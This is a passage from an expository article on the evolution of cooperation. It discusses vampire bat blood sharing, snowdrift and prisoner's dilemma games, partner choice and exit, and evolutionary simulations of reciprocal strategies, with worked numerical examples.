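| 4 | 45 hours | 45 hours | 0 | 1 |

The pair gains most when the full bat gives half its blood, but a smaller gift doesn't require as long a relationship. The last column uses the earlier formula for roles decided by a fair coin, 2c/(b + c). Here δ is the chance that the pair will have another night on which only one of them has fed. If two adults each fail to feed on 7% of nights, independently, this happens on about one night in eight.

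Splitting the donation among several givers also reduces their total loss. Two full bats that give one unit each lose 6 hours in total, while one bat that gives both units loses 9.

The failure rates make exchange between an adult and a young bat much less even. The adult would be the giver on 87% of the nights when only one of them had fed. For gifts of one unit, the adult would need δ of at least 0.84, compared with 0.22 with another adult. Reciprocity is therefore a poor explanation for feeding the young, but kinship is a good one.

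How much a donation matters depends on how soon a hungry bat starves. Gender-Inclusive Biology, a teaching website, repeats a 1990 estimate by the biologist Gerald Wilkinson that about 80% of vampire bats would die each year without food sharing, compared with about 25% with it. The estimate assumes that a bat dies after missing two meals in a row. If a bat has a 7% chance of failing to feed each night, 81% of bats would miss two meals in a row at least once a year, close to Wilkinson's figure. But if death takes three missed meals, as Scientific American's *Blood Ties* says, the share drops to 11%. Denault and McFarlane, in *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus*, say that bats can starve in as little as 48 to 72 hours, a range that covers both cases. A donation can clearly save a life, but the 80% figure depends heavily on the two-meal assumption.

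### Do the bats reciprocate?

Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, reported that sharing among wild bats depended equally on how closely two bats were related and on an index of their opportunity to reciprocate. The study became a textbook example of reciprocity. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, review its evidence, which includes very few gifts between unrelated wild bats. Of 110 sharings, 70% were mothers feeding their pups. In 21 of the others, the researchers knew how the two bats were related and how often they roosted together. Sixteen of these were between close relatives and only one was between non-relatives.

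Having an opportunity to reciprocate also doesn't show that a bat returned a meal. Wilkinson had better evidence of this from nine captive bats, nearly all of them unrelated. Each night one bat went without food and then rejoined the others, which had fed. Bats fed a hungry companion 13 times, and in 12 of these cases the two came from the same wild population. Six times, a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat it had fed before, and four times it did. That is more than chance would predict, but the sample is tiny.

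Carter and Wilkinson later induced 204 donations in a captive colony over two years. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much the other gave in return over the long run. Relatedness had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for returned help, grooming and the donor's sex. Donations correlated only weakly (0.28) with the partner's most recent donation, and a hungry bat received food from four partners on average. If these bats reciprocate, they don't follow tit-for-tat, which copies a single partner's last move.

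A large gain from exchange was not enough to make strangers start sharing. Carter and Wilkinson housed together five female bats from sites 20 to 90 kilometres apart and fasted them in three sets of trials over about five weeks. The hungry bats eventually begged, but none received food. In the later experiment described above, some unfamiliar bats did come to share food, after first grooming each other.

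The low cost of giving also makes rival explanations more plausible. In the invented example, a gift of one unit has c/b = 1/8, so under Hamilton's rule selection favours it between any bats more closely related than cousins. In some models that Carter and Wilkinson discuss, feeding roost-mates indiscriminately is advantageous once average relatedness in the roost exceeds just 0.05. Wilkinson's estimates for wild groups ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. Pseudo-reciprocity is also possible, because a surviving roost-mate may help keep the donor's young warm or lead the donor to prey.

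Carter and Wilkinson object that indiscriminate feeding does not fit the bats' consistent preferences for particular partners. They also doubt that begging bats force others to give, since donors started most of the feedings. But they concede that symmetrical giving does not prove reciprocity. They call for a test that makes a bat unable to return food and checks whether its partners then give it less. Discover Wildlife's *The vampire that regurgitates its bloody stomach contents to hungry roost-mates* reports later work suggesting that bats also feed non-relatives to widen the network they can fall back on.

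### When helpers share in what they produce

A bat gets none of the blood it gives away, but the snowdrift game describes cases in which the helper gets a share of the benefit. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) explains the name with two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each would rather stay in the car while the other shovels, but shovelling alone is better than never getting home.

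Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, show how diminishing returns can produce this game. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by c. The first contribution creates a benefit b, which all players, including the contributor, share equally. The second creates only w times as much. The discount depends on how many players contribute, not on when they contribute.

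With two players, each receives half of the total benefit. For b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.25, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | b(1 + w)/2 − c = 1.5 | b/2 − c = 1 |
| **Do not** | b/2 = 2 | 0 |

A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2 if it contributes alone, but only 0.5 if its partner has already contributed. Each player therefore does best by contributing only when the other doesn't.

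Selection then keeps both types in the population. Let x be the share of contributors. On average, a contribution returns 2(1 − x) + 0.5x to the player that makes it, which equals the cost of 1 when x is two thirds. Below that share, contributors earn more than non-contributors and increase, and above it they earn less and decline. In general, the equilibrium share is (1 − 2c/b)/(1 − w).

Two thirds of the agents thus cooperate without remembering anything, recognising anyone or meeting the same partner twice. The agents still face a social dilemma, because each earns 1.33 on average at this equilibrium but would earn 1.5 if all contributed.

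In the donation game, by contrast, an agent's help benefits only others, so diminishing returns alone do not create a snowdrift game. The helper must also receive enough of the benefit to be better off helping when no one else does.

Changing b and w gives four different games, shown here with c = 1:

| b | w | Net gain from contributing alone | Net gain from contributing second | Outcome without memory |
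|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Nobody contributes (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Two thirds contribute (snowdrift game) |
| 4 | 0.75 | +1 | +0.5 | Everyone contributes (by-product mutualism) |
| 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 | +0.5 | Everyone contributes if more than a third do at the start; otherwise nobody does |

It can be hard to tell which game real organisms are playing. Some yeast cells secrete an enzyme that releases food for their neighbours as well as themselves. Hauert and colleagues think a snowdrift game fits this better than the prisoner's dilemma biologists had assumed, because cells that didn't make the enzyme did better only when a substantial part of the population made it. The game is also unclear for sticklebacks, small fish that approach predators in pairs to inspect them. Experiments have confirmed that a fish does best if its partner goes alone,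 next best if both go, and worse if it goes alone itself. They have not settled whether a fish that goes alone does better or worse than if neither goes, and the answer determines which of the two games they are playing.

### Should both help, or should they take turns?

If both players contribute, the pair earns b(1 + w) − 2c in total. If only one does, it earns b − c. The second contribution therefore adds wb − c, which raises the total only if w is greater than c/b. If w is less than c/b, the pair earns most when exactly one player contributes each round, and alternating splits the gain equally.

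With b = 4 and c = 1, the turning point is w = 0.25, the value in the example above. The table gives average payoffs per player and round:

| w | Both always contribute | They take turns | Random pairs at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) name the two arrangements after the payoffs players collect. Constant mutual cooperation is R-reciprocity, and alternating between S and T is ST-reciprocity. Alternating gives a higher payoff when S + T is greater than 2R, the reverse of the second condition in the textbook definition of the prisoner's dilemma.

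This difference doesn't appear in the usual snowdrift story. In Doebeli and Hauert's version, a cleared road is worth b to each driver, and two drivers who both shovel split the cost c. With b = 2 and c = 1, this gives the same four payoffs as the example: 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Shovelling together and taking turns always tie in their version because the total work is the same. When a second contribution has the same cost as the first but adds less benefit, either arrangement can give the higher average payoff.

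Turn-taking needs coordination but no threat of punishment. At w = 0.1, the agent whose turn it is to contribute earns 1 by doing so and 0 by refusing. Its partner earns 2 by resting and 1.2 by joining in. Neither gains by breaking the arrangement in that round, so turn-taking can hold even if the relationship is about to end.

Agents can have difficulty agreeing on whose turn it is to contribute. An agent that never contributes earns 2 every round if its partner gives in and always contributes, and the partner loses 1 each round that it refuses. A visible difference between the agents can settle who contributes. Doebeli and Hauert describe a strategy for contests over territory, called Bourgeois, which fights when it holds the territory and retreats when it doesn't. Agents could use a similar cue to decide who contributes, though evolving agents may not find one.

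Reciprocity matters more when w lies between c/b and 2c/b. The pair then does best if both players contribute, but each earns more in the current round by letting the other contribute alone. At w = 0.4, an agent gains 0.2 by holding back once. If its partner responds by never contributing again, the agent does best by contributing alone, which earns it 1 per round instead of 1.8. Holding back is therefore unprofitable if δ is at least 0.2. In general, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − wb/(2c).

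In the donation game, carrying out the threat to end cooperation hurts both agents. Here, the agent that carries out the threat earns 2 per round if the offender gives in, which is more than it earned from mutual cooperation. It therefore has good reason to punish but little reason to forgive an accident.

Tit-for-tat offers weaker protection because it lets an offender return to cooperation. An agent that alternates between holding back and contributing earns 2, then 1, and so on. At w = 0.25, this averages 1.5, the same as constant cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first. So tit-for-tat can't deter alternation at any δ below 1, even though the same payoffs support plenty of cooperation without it.

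### When agents choose how much to give

So far each agent has either helped or not, but many forms of help, such as a gift of blood, vary in amount. In a donation game with variable help, an agent that gives x and receives y earns B(y) − C(x), where B is the benefit of receiving and C is the cost of giving. Without repetition, an agent always earns more by giving less, so the amount given evolves to zero however quickly the benefit levels off.

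Repetition lets an agent adjust its next gift to its partner's last one. Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied simple rules of this kind in a game with errors. The cooperative strategies that could resist defectors made a high first offer, always offered more than the partner had just given, and offered full cooperation only to a fully cooperative partner. Cooperation could emerge only if b(1 − p) was greater than c, where p is the error rate. This requirement is very loose. With b = 3 and c = 1, it rules out only error rates of two thirds or more.

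But cooperation in their model did not last. More generous strategies replaced the ones that could resist defectors, and defectors then exploited these generous strategies. The population either cycled endlessly or settled into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. The drift towards leniency that undermines tit-for-tat therefore also occurs when agents can give any amount of help. According to Doebeli and Hauert, the raise-the-stakes strategies described earlier have a similar weakness, because selection among slightly different versions gradually lowers how much they give.

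In Killingback and Doebeli's (2002) model, an agent bases its next gift on its own last payoff instead of its partner's last gift. It gives x = kp + d, where p is now that payoff, d is what the agent gives after earning nothing, and k sets how strongly it reacts. Doebeli and Hauert report that cooperation can evolve and persist under such rules if the benefit rises steeply enough for small gifts.

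An invented example shows why the steepness matters. Let B(y) = 4y − y² and C(x) = x, so that a small gift brings the recipient about four times what the giver loses, and the ratio falls as gifts grow. Two agents with k = 0.5 and d = 0.1 begin by giving 0.1 each. Both earn 0.29, so both give 0.245 in the next round, then 0.44, and their gifts level off at about 1.17. If B(y) were only 1.5y, the same agents would never give more than about 0.13. If one agent gives nothing, the other's losses keep its gifts below 0.1 after the first round. Under this rule, agents can therefore build on small successes without observing what their partners gave, and a defector can take only a limited amount.

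### How a uniform population can split in two

The result changes again if agents also benefit from their own contributions. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004) analysed a snowdrift game with variable contributions, in which an agent that contributes x while its partner contributes y earns B(x + y) − C(x). The benefit B depends on the total contribution, but the loss C depends only on the agent's own. According to Doebeli and Hauert, contributions may fall to zero, rise to the maximum, go to either extreme depending on where the population starts, or settle at an intermediate level. They may also move to an intermediate level, after which the population splits into high and low contributors.

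Two of the schedules that they simulated show what makes the difference. In both, contributions first evolve to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Schedule A: B(z) = 6z − 1.4z² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x²
- Schedule B: B(z) = 7z − 1.5z² and C(x) = 4.6x − x²

Once everyone else gives 0.6, an agent earns:

| Its own contribution | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 3.02 | 3.84 |
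| 1 | 3.06 | 3.76 |

Under schedule B, when the other agents give 0.6, an agent does best by giving 0.6 too, so the population stays there. Under schedule A, giving 0.6 is the worst choice in that population. Agents that give more and agents that give less both do better, so selection drives the two groups apart.

The benefit to the receiver levels off under both schedules, so this alone cannot explain the split. The cost also levels off, and under schedule A it does so faster than the benefit. Starting to help under that schedule adds a lot to the cost, while helping more adds relatively little, so it is better to give a lot of help or none than a moderate amount.

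If the groups end up giving 0 and 1, they play an ordinary snowdrift game with payoffs of 4.60, 3.44, 1.64 and 0, and about 59% of agents give the full amount. The average payoff falls from 3.02 before the split to 2.69 after it, even though each small change benefited the agents that made it. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback call this outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune".

### Why cooperation is not enough to show reciprocity

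In both populations, a stable majority of agents bear costs to help others, some of them repeatedly and with the same partner, but none of them is responding to what its partner did. A high rate of cooperation is therefore evidence of reciprocity only if agents lose by giving help that isn't returned under the reward schedule.

A better test is to control the partner's behaviour. In the snowdrift game with payoffs of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, different kinds of agent respond in different ways:

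| Agent | Partner always contributes | Partner never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best move for the current round | Holds back | Contributes |
| Always contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| Reciprocates | Contributes | Holds back |

An agent that pursues its immediate interest thus does the opposite of a reciprocator. Averaging contributions over many partners could hide this difference, because both agents might contribute about equally often.

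Changing who meets whom can also affect the two games differently. Doebeli and Hauert report that when agents without memory interact only with their neighbours on a grid, cooperators can survive in the prisoner's dilemma by forming compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, the same arrangement usually reduces cooperation unless the cost of cooperating is low, because each agent does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours. Cooperators then form thin, branching groups that defectors can exploit from many sides.

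The bats may not fit neatly into either game. If a donor gains nothing from a roost-mate's survival except future meals, feeding it is a donation, and the donor makes up its loss only if the roost-mate feeds it later. But if every bat in the roost benefits from having that roost-mate alive, each potential donor wants it fed but would prefer that another bat do it. A bat that refused to feed a hungry companion might then be withholding help from a poor partner or leaving the job to another bat.

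## What if agents can leave a partner for a new one?

The tournaments assigned every program its opponents. A program could retaliate against a partner that exploited it, but neither could leave. Outside a tournament, agents can often choose, refuse or leave their partners. This lets cooperators get away from cheats, but it also helps cheats avoid punishment. Cheats have the greatest advantage when the benefit of help declines within each partnership and resets with a new partner, because a new partner is then worth more than an old one.

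### Taking the first benefit and moving on

A short derivation gives the size of the problem. Suppose agents live so long that only their average payoff per round matters, and every new partner helps at the first meeting. Finding a new partner costs s. An agent could live in three ways:

- A cheat takes one full benefit b, gives nothing and moves on, earning b − s per round.
- A loyal cooperator stays and earns the average benefit of the relationship minus c.
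- An honest rotator exchanges one act with each partner and moves on, earning b − c − s.

Loyalty does better than honest rotation only if s is at least the gap between b and the average benefit. It does better than cheating only if s is at least that gap plus c. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and an average benefit of 2, which is roughly the average over the first five acts if each is worth 80% of the one before.

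| Search cost s | Cheat | Honest rotator | Loyal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the decline, the loyal cooperator would earn 2 in every row. A search cost of 1 would deter cheats, and no honest agent would gain by leaving. With the decline, deterring cheats takes a search cost of 2, and if the search cost is below 1, even honest cooperators do better by rotating. Once everyone leaves after a single round, no agent can repay or punish a partner, so withholding help is always the better choice.

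Longer stays do not solve this if agents plan when to leave. With r = 0.8, a constant cost of helping and a search cost of 1, an honest agent would earn the most (1.2 per round) by changing partners after every second act. But agents would then know that the second round is the last, so they would have no reason to help in it, and therefore none in the first. Cooperation failed in the same way when agents could foresee when help would stop being worthwhile.

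### Who is looking for a partner?

The derivation assumed that new partners always help. But loyal cooperators spend most of their time in lasting pairs, so cheats make up a larger share of the agents looking for partners. If only a share x of these agents help at the first meeting, the cheat earns xb − s. With free search, loyalty does at least as well as cheating if x is at most two thirds without the decline, or one third with it.

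*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) tested whether this effect can sustain cooperation by itself. Each of the 400 agents either always cooperated or always defected. An agent could respond to its partner only by staying or leaving, and it had one rule for a partner that cooperated and another for a partner that defected, which makes eight possible strategies. Single agents were paired at random, with no penalty for searching. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, each 1 higher than in the running example.

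When agents lived for fewer than eight rounds on average, almost none cooperated. When they lived for more than 30, the population reached a cooperative state from any starting point. Between those lifespans, the population could settle either in the cooperative state or in one with almost no cooperation. At 20 rounds, about 68% of pairs in the cooperative state consisted of two cooperators.

The strategy that made this possible always cooperates and leaves a partner that defects. One name for it is out-for-tat. In a run that began with cooperators who never left, defectors first spread by staying with these cooperators and exploiting them. As the cooperators died out, the defectors had fewer agents to exploit, and out-for-tat players took over by pairing up with one another. When agents live 20 rounds on average and mutation is very rare, the model's formulas give a population in which defectors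 are only 9% of all agents but 39% of the singles.

Leaving is still a weaker punishment than withholding help. Under the same formulas, the continuation probability δ must be at least 0.75, compared with one third for tit-for-tat against a constant defector when nobody can leave.

A per-partner decline makes the requirement much stricter. Suppose the benefit is b in the first round with a partner and b₂ in every later round. Extending the model's equations to this schedule (again a derivation, not a simulation result) shows that out-for-tat can survive only if a cooperating pair can expect at least

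4bc/(b₂ − c)²

further rounds after the first. For b = 3 and c = 1, this is three rounds without a decline and twelve if b₂ is 2. The average life an agent needs rises from 7.5 rounds to about 25. Exit can therefore support cooperation even when new partners are more valuable, but only among agents that live long enough for a good relationship to make up for the search.

The idea also works for agents that move around. Gibbons and colleagues describe Aktipis's (2004) Walk Away rule, in which agents in a spatial prisoner's dilemma move in response to how their partner behaves. Earlier researchers saw mobility mainly as a danger, because defectors could exploit one cluster of cooperators and move to the next. Walking away works less well when partners are hard to find or mistakes are common, since an agent that leaves because of a mistake gives up a good partner.

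### Leaving compared with retaliating

Agents in these models could not change how they treated a partner they stayed with. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) let agents either leave a partner or change how they treated one. They simulated populations of 100 agents whose strategies were small machines with internal states. In each state an agent cooperated, defected or, in one set of simulations, left. Mutation could change the machines in any way, so the researchers did not have to choose the competing strategies in advance.

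Graser and colleagues found that cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it at every combination of continuation probability and benefit they tried. Averaged over continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95 and benefits from 1 to 6 times the cost, it was 42% higher. Where the range stops affects the size of this increase, as they acknowledge, but not its direction.

Part of the explanation is that populations escaped from universal defection sooner. If everyone defects and stays, a mutant that defects and leaves does equally well and can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a second mutant can defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate with any partner that also stayed. Defectors don't exploit this second mutant because they leave after the first round.

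The other part concerns punishment. Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that both defect once and then cooperate. If the partner defects after that, one strategy withholds help for good and the other leaves. Withholding punishes cheats more when they are rare, because it ties them to a partner that gives nothing, while leaving frees them to exploit someone else. Leaving punishes them more when they are common, because the cheats it frees mostly meet other cheats. In a population of these two strategies and constant defectors, leaving did better than withholding whenever cooperation eventually won.

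This advantage also appears when agents make mistakes. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) studied all 162 memory-one strategies that can cooperate, defect or leave. When outside events rarely separated pairs, cooperation was significantly higher and more robust if agents had the option to leave. At moderate rates of error and experimentation, the strategies that never leave, including tit-for-tat, almost disappeared. A strategy's success in Axelrod's tournaments is therefore poor evidence of how it would do if its partners could leave.

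None of these models made help less valuable with each repetition. If help does lose value this way, separation can reward a cheat. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies learning agents that stay paired only if both cooperate. If rewards reset with each new partner, this rule would give every cheat a partner whose help was worth more, without the cheat having to search for one.

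### Cautious first moves

If agents can switch partners without losing any payoff, no population can last if everyone cooperates at the first meeting. A mutant that defects against each new partner and then leaves would earn b every round, while the others earn b − c. Graser and colleagues explain that stable cooperation must therefore begin with one or more rounds of mutual defection. Economists call this a trust-building phase, although the trust comes from staying with the partner rather than from defecting.

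The waiting phase can deter cheats because they must go through it again with every new partner. When b = 3, c = 1 and δ is at least 1/2, one round of waiting is enough to deter a cheat that defects at the first chance and then leaves. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.37. Longer waiting brings the threshold closer to 1/3, the value for tit-for-tat without exit, but each member of a new pair loses the 2 points it could have earned in every waiting round.

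When the benefit declines separately with each partner, new partners must wait longer before they start helping each other. Suppose again that agents are long-lived and search is free, with an average benefit of 2 that falls only when help is given. With one waiting round, a cheat collects 3 every two rounds, or 1.5 per round, while a loyal cooperator earns only 1. A second waiting round lowers the cheat's average to 1. It also stops honest rotation, which would then earn only two thirds of a point per round. Agents can get similar protection by giving little at first, as the egg-trading worms do with their small first clutches.

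### Choosing and refusing known partners

Cheats cannot escape as easily in a small group whose members remember one another. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion (1994) found that mutual cooperation emerged faster when players could choose and refuse partners than when every player had to play every other.

Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues examined this system in more detail in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, using Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each generation, thirty players went through 150 rounds of choosing partners, and then offspring of the top twenty scorers replaced the bottom ten. Each player kept an estimate of the payoff it could expect from every other player, starting at 3. After each interaction, the new estimate was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest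 payoff. In each round, a player made an offer to the partner it rated highest and refused anyone it rated below 1.6.

A player exploited once would lower its estimate from 3 to 2.1 and still accept that partner. A second exploitation would lower the estimate to 1.47, and the player would refuse that partner from then on. Two constant defectors would refuse to play each other after four games.

With these settings, nearly all of the 40 simulated populations ended either with full cooperation or with about one defection per partner followed by cooperation. With random partners, the results varied much more and average payoffs were lower. Partner choice also helped some exploiters. In several populations, players that defected once and then cooperated sought out unconditional cooperators and stayed with them.

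Refusal could also end cooperation altogether. When the researchers raised the payoff for being refused from 1 to 2.75, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation, players in many populations defected until nobody would play with anybody. Ashlock and colleagues call such players wallflowers. Some populations also stopped playing when players gave recent payoffs more weight, so that they refused a partner after being exploited once. When the researchers doubled the population to 60 and allowed 400 rounds, play continued at two such settings, probably because a larger initial population was more likely to contain several cooperators who could find one another.

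These simulations also produced a form of rotation. If players initially expected more than 3 from a stranger, they kept trying new partners because mutual cooperation gave them less than they expected. If they expected less than 3, they stayed with the first cooperator they met. Cooperative populations appeared in both cases. Rotation did less harm than it does in the derivation above because players moved within a small group whose members remembered them.

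With a per-partner decline, an agent would be right to expect more value from a new partner, but it would eventually run out of new partners. If each partner had only five acts worth giving, the other 29 players could offer an agent 145 such acts in total. A cheat in a large anonymous population would not face this limit.

### When leaving means not playing

Sometimes an agent leaves for an outside option, such as feeding alone, instead of a new partner. *Modeling alliance activity* (Arend and Seale, 2005) treats business alliances as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either firm can exit at each stage. In its solution, each partner's expected average payoff equals what it could have earned elsewhere (its opportunity cost).

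In the donation game, a good outside option can make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose an agent can earn e per round alone. If its partner responds to cheating by leaving, the cheat gets b once and then e every round after, instead of nothing. Cooperation therefore requires δ ≥ c/(b − e). With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 1/3 at e = 0 to 1/2 at e = 1, and reaches 1 at e = 2, where an agent earns as much alone as it does from mutual cooperation.

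An outside option can protect agents from exploitation without making them cooperate. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models agents that can commit to cooperating and then leave the game. The exit option made agents much more willing to accept a commitment, but most then left instead of cooperating. In models where loners (agents that opt out) get a higher payoff than mutual defectors, cooperators, defectors and loners can coexist, although *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* notes that they usually replace one another in an endless cycle.

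### Competing for good partners

Agents can leave partners that cheat, and they can also leave honest partners that have less to offer than others. In 1994, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein called this kind of exchange a biological market, in which individuals compete to be chosen and supply and demand affect how much each must give.

Being able to leave a partner makes agents more generous, but it also lets those in demand take most of the gains. In the earlier example of unequal partners, every agent loses 1 by helping, but strong agents give help worth 3 and weak ones only 1.5. In an assigned pair that exchanges acts one for one, the strong agent earns 0.5 per round and the weak one 2. If agents can choose freely, strong agents will pair with one another and earn 2 each, leaving the weak with 0.5 each. A weak agent can compete by helping twice for every act it receives.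 Its strong partner then earns 2, as it would with another strong agent, and the weak agent earns 1. If strong agents are scarce, competition can push weak agents to give two and a half acts for each one they receive, and they then earn no more than they would with each other.

If help from the same partner loses value with each act, a good partner is one whose help stays valuable. Help that starts at 3 and keeps 80% of its value each time is worth less in total over five acts than help that is always worth 2.2. An agent that meant to stay would choose the wrong partner if it judged by the first act.

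Reputation lets agents judge a partner before the first act. Graser and colleagues left it out to isolate the effect of leaving, but they expect information about past behaviour to strengthen partner choice. In the long-lived example with free search, suppose a share q of new partners know that an agent has cheated and refuse to help it. The cheat then earns 3(1 − q) per round. Loyal pairs do at least as well if q is at least one third without the decline, or at least two thirds with it.

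Honest rotation is easier to protect, because honest agents keep their good reputation when they change partners. They earn 2 per round, so honest rotation earns as much as cheating once a third of new partners know who has cheated. If searching for a partner didn't reduce earnings, a population of honest rotators would earn twice as much as loyal pairs whose help had lost value. But the rotators would be helping strangers with a good reputation rather than returning help to partners who had helped them.

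## When do evolving strategies reach reciprocity?

Most of the calculations so far began with reciprocators already in the population. But mutation must create a reciprocal strategy before selection can spread it, and chance may later remove it. Researchers study this process with agents whose strategies are short lists of probabilities, such as the four numbers that define a memory-one strategy.

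### From a search program to a cycle

An early version used lists of fixed moves instead of probabilities. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the contestants of his tournaments with a genetic algorithm, a search method that recombines and mutates the more successful candidates. Each strategy was a list of 70 entries. Sixty-four gave its move after each possible three-round history, and the other six were used to start the game. Twenty random lists played 151-round games against eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod chose these eight because scores against them predicted a program's overall result almost perfectly.

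After 50 generations, most populations consisted of rules that made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical rule did substantially better than tit-for-tat. It defected on the first move, used its opponent's replies to work out whether it could exploit that opponent, and cooperated if it could not. Axelrod did not consider such rules better in general, because they depended on an exploitable opponent that never became rarer.

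In ten more runs, the strategies played one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few opponents responded to it and defecting against an unresponsive opponent scores higher than cooperating. After 10 or 20 generations, players that reciprocated began to do well with one another, and cooperation recovered. The runs were too short to show whether it would last. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives their length as 50 to 150 generations. In a later simulation by Kristian Lindgren, which ran for up to 90,000 generations, cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly.

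Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied strategies that cooperate with some probability. In 1992, they examined reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat allowed cooperation to emerge in mixed populations, but more generous strategies then replaced it. In 1993, they let agents also respond to their own last move, and win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit-for-tat when players sometimes made mistakes.

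These simulations revealed a cycle. Among constant defectors, tit-for-tat has a small advantage because it loses little to them and does well with other tit-for-tat players. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated that a single tit-for-tat mutant in a population of 100 has a 1.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage. Once tit-for-tat is common, more forgiving strategies spread because they avoid long runs of retaliation after mistakes. If strategies become too forgiving, defectors spread again.

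Defectors can return after less drift when the cost of helping, c, is higher relative to its benefit, b. Suppose agents always return help and forgive a defection with probability g. In a long game, a constant defector receives b in a fraction g of the rounds, so it earns gb per round, while the others earn b − c. Defectors do better once g exceeds 1 − c/b, the rate given earlier for generous tit-for-tat. If c is 0.95b, that happens when agents forgive more than one defection in twenty. The same limit applies to the share of unconditional cooperators in a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat.

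### Why no strategy is permanently stable

García and van Veelen explain why no strategy can stop the cycle if the set of possible strategies is unlimited. In a sufficiently long repeated prisoner's dilemma, every strategy that resists direct invasion can still be invaded indirectly. A mutant that earns exactly as much as the residents spreads by chance, which allows a second mutant to invade that could not have done so alone. For example, always-cooperate spreads among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then invade.

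Defection is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a mutant defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Among constant defectors it also defects in every round, so it earns the same as they do and can become common by chance. An agent that always cooperates would then lose c in the first round with such a partner and gain b − c in every later round. With b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability δ of 0.9, it would earn 17 on average, while the residents earn nothing from one another.

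Limiting the strategies or adding mistakes can close some of these routes, which is how win-stay lose-shift can be stable among memory-one strategies. But if neither cooperation nor defection lasts indefinitely, average cooperation in a simulation depends on how long each lasts. García and van Veelen argue that how agents explore new strategies matters more for this than how sophisticated the strategies are.

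### Why cooperation seemed to need cheap help

Many earlier studies assumed that mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population is then almost always uniform, which makes the calculations much faster.

*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) uses a simple model in which a random reactive strategy challenges a uniform population. Apart from occasional random replacements, the challenger takes over if it earns more against the residents than they earn against one another. Each extra act of cooperation costs the challenger c and raises its chance of receiving the benefit b by the difference between the residents' probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. More cooperative challengers succeed if this difference is greater than c/b, and less cooperative ones succeed if it is smaller.

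Among strategies that cooperate more readily after cooperation than after defection, the share that responds strongly enough for a partner to gain by cooperating is (1 − c/b)², where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit. That share is 49% when c/b is 0.3, 25% at 0.5, and only 0.25% at 0.95. Across all reactive strategies, with very few random replacements, cooperation was more common than defection only when c/b was below about 0.23.

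Other models with rare mutation were somewhat more favourable to cooperation, but high levels of it still seemed to require a benefit at least twice the cost. One proposed remedy was a longer memory. Theorists had found a strategy that could sustain full cooperation with a benefit of 1.2 times the cost, but it had to remember five rounds, and nobody knew whether it would evolve.

### How frequent mutation can help

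In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found that agents did not need a longer memory to cooperate. They simulated 100 or 200 agents with reactive strategies and varied the mutation rate, the chance that an agent adopts a random strategy when it updates. When mutations were extremely rare, agents cooperated little if helping cost more than half the benefit. At a mutation rate of about 1%, they cooperated often even when helping cost more than that.

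Cooperation was highest at an intermediate mutation rate. When agents chose strategies entirely at random, they cooperated half of the time. As the mutation rate fell from there, cooperation first dropped towards zero, because selection favoured defectors when most strategies were random. Cooperation then jumped to nearly full at a rate of about 10%, and disappeared again at very low rates.

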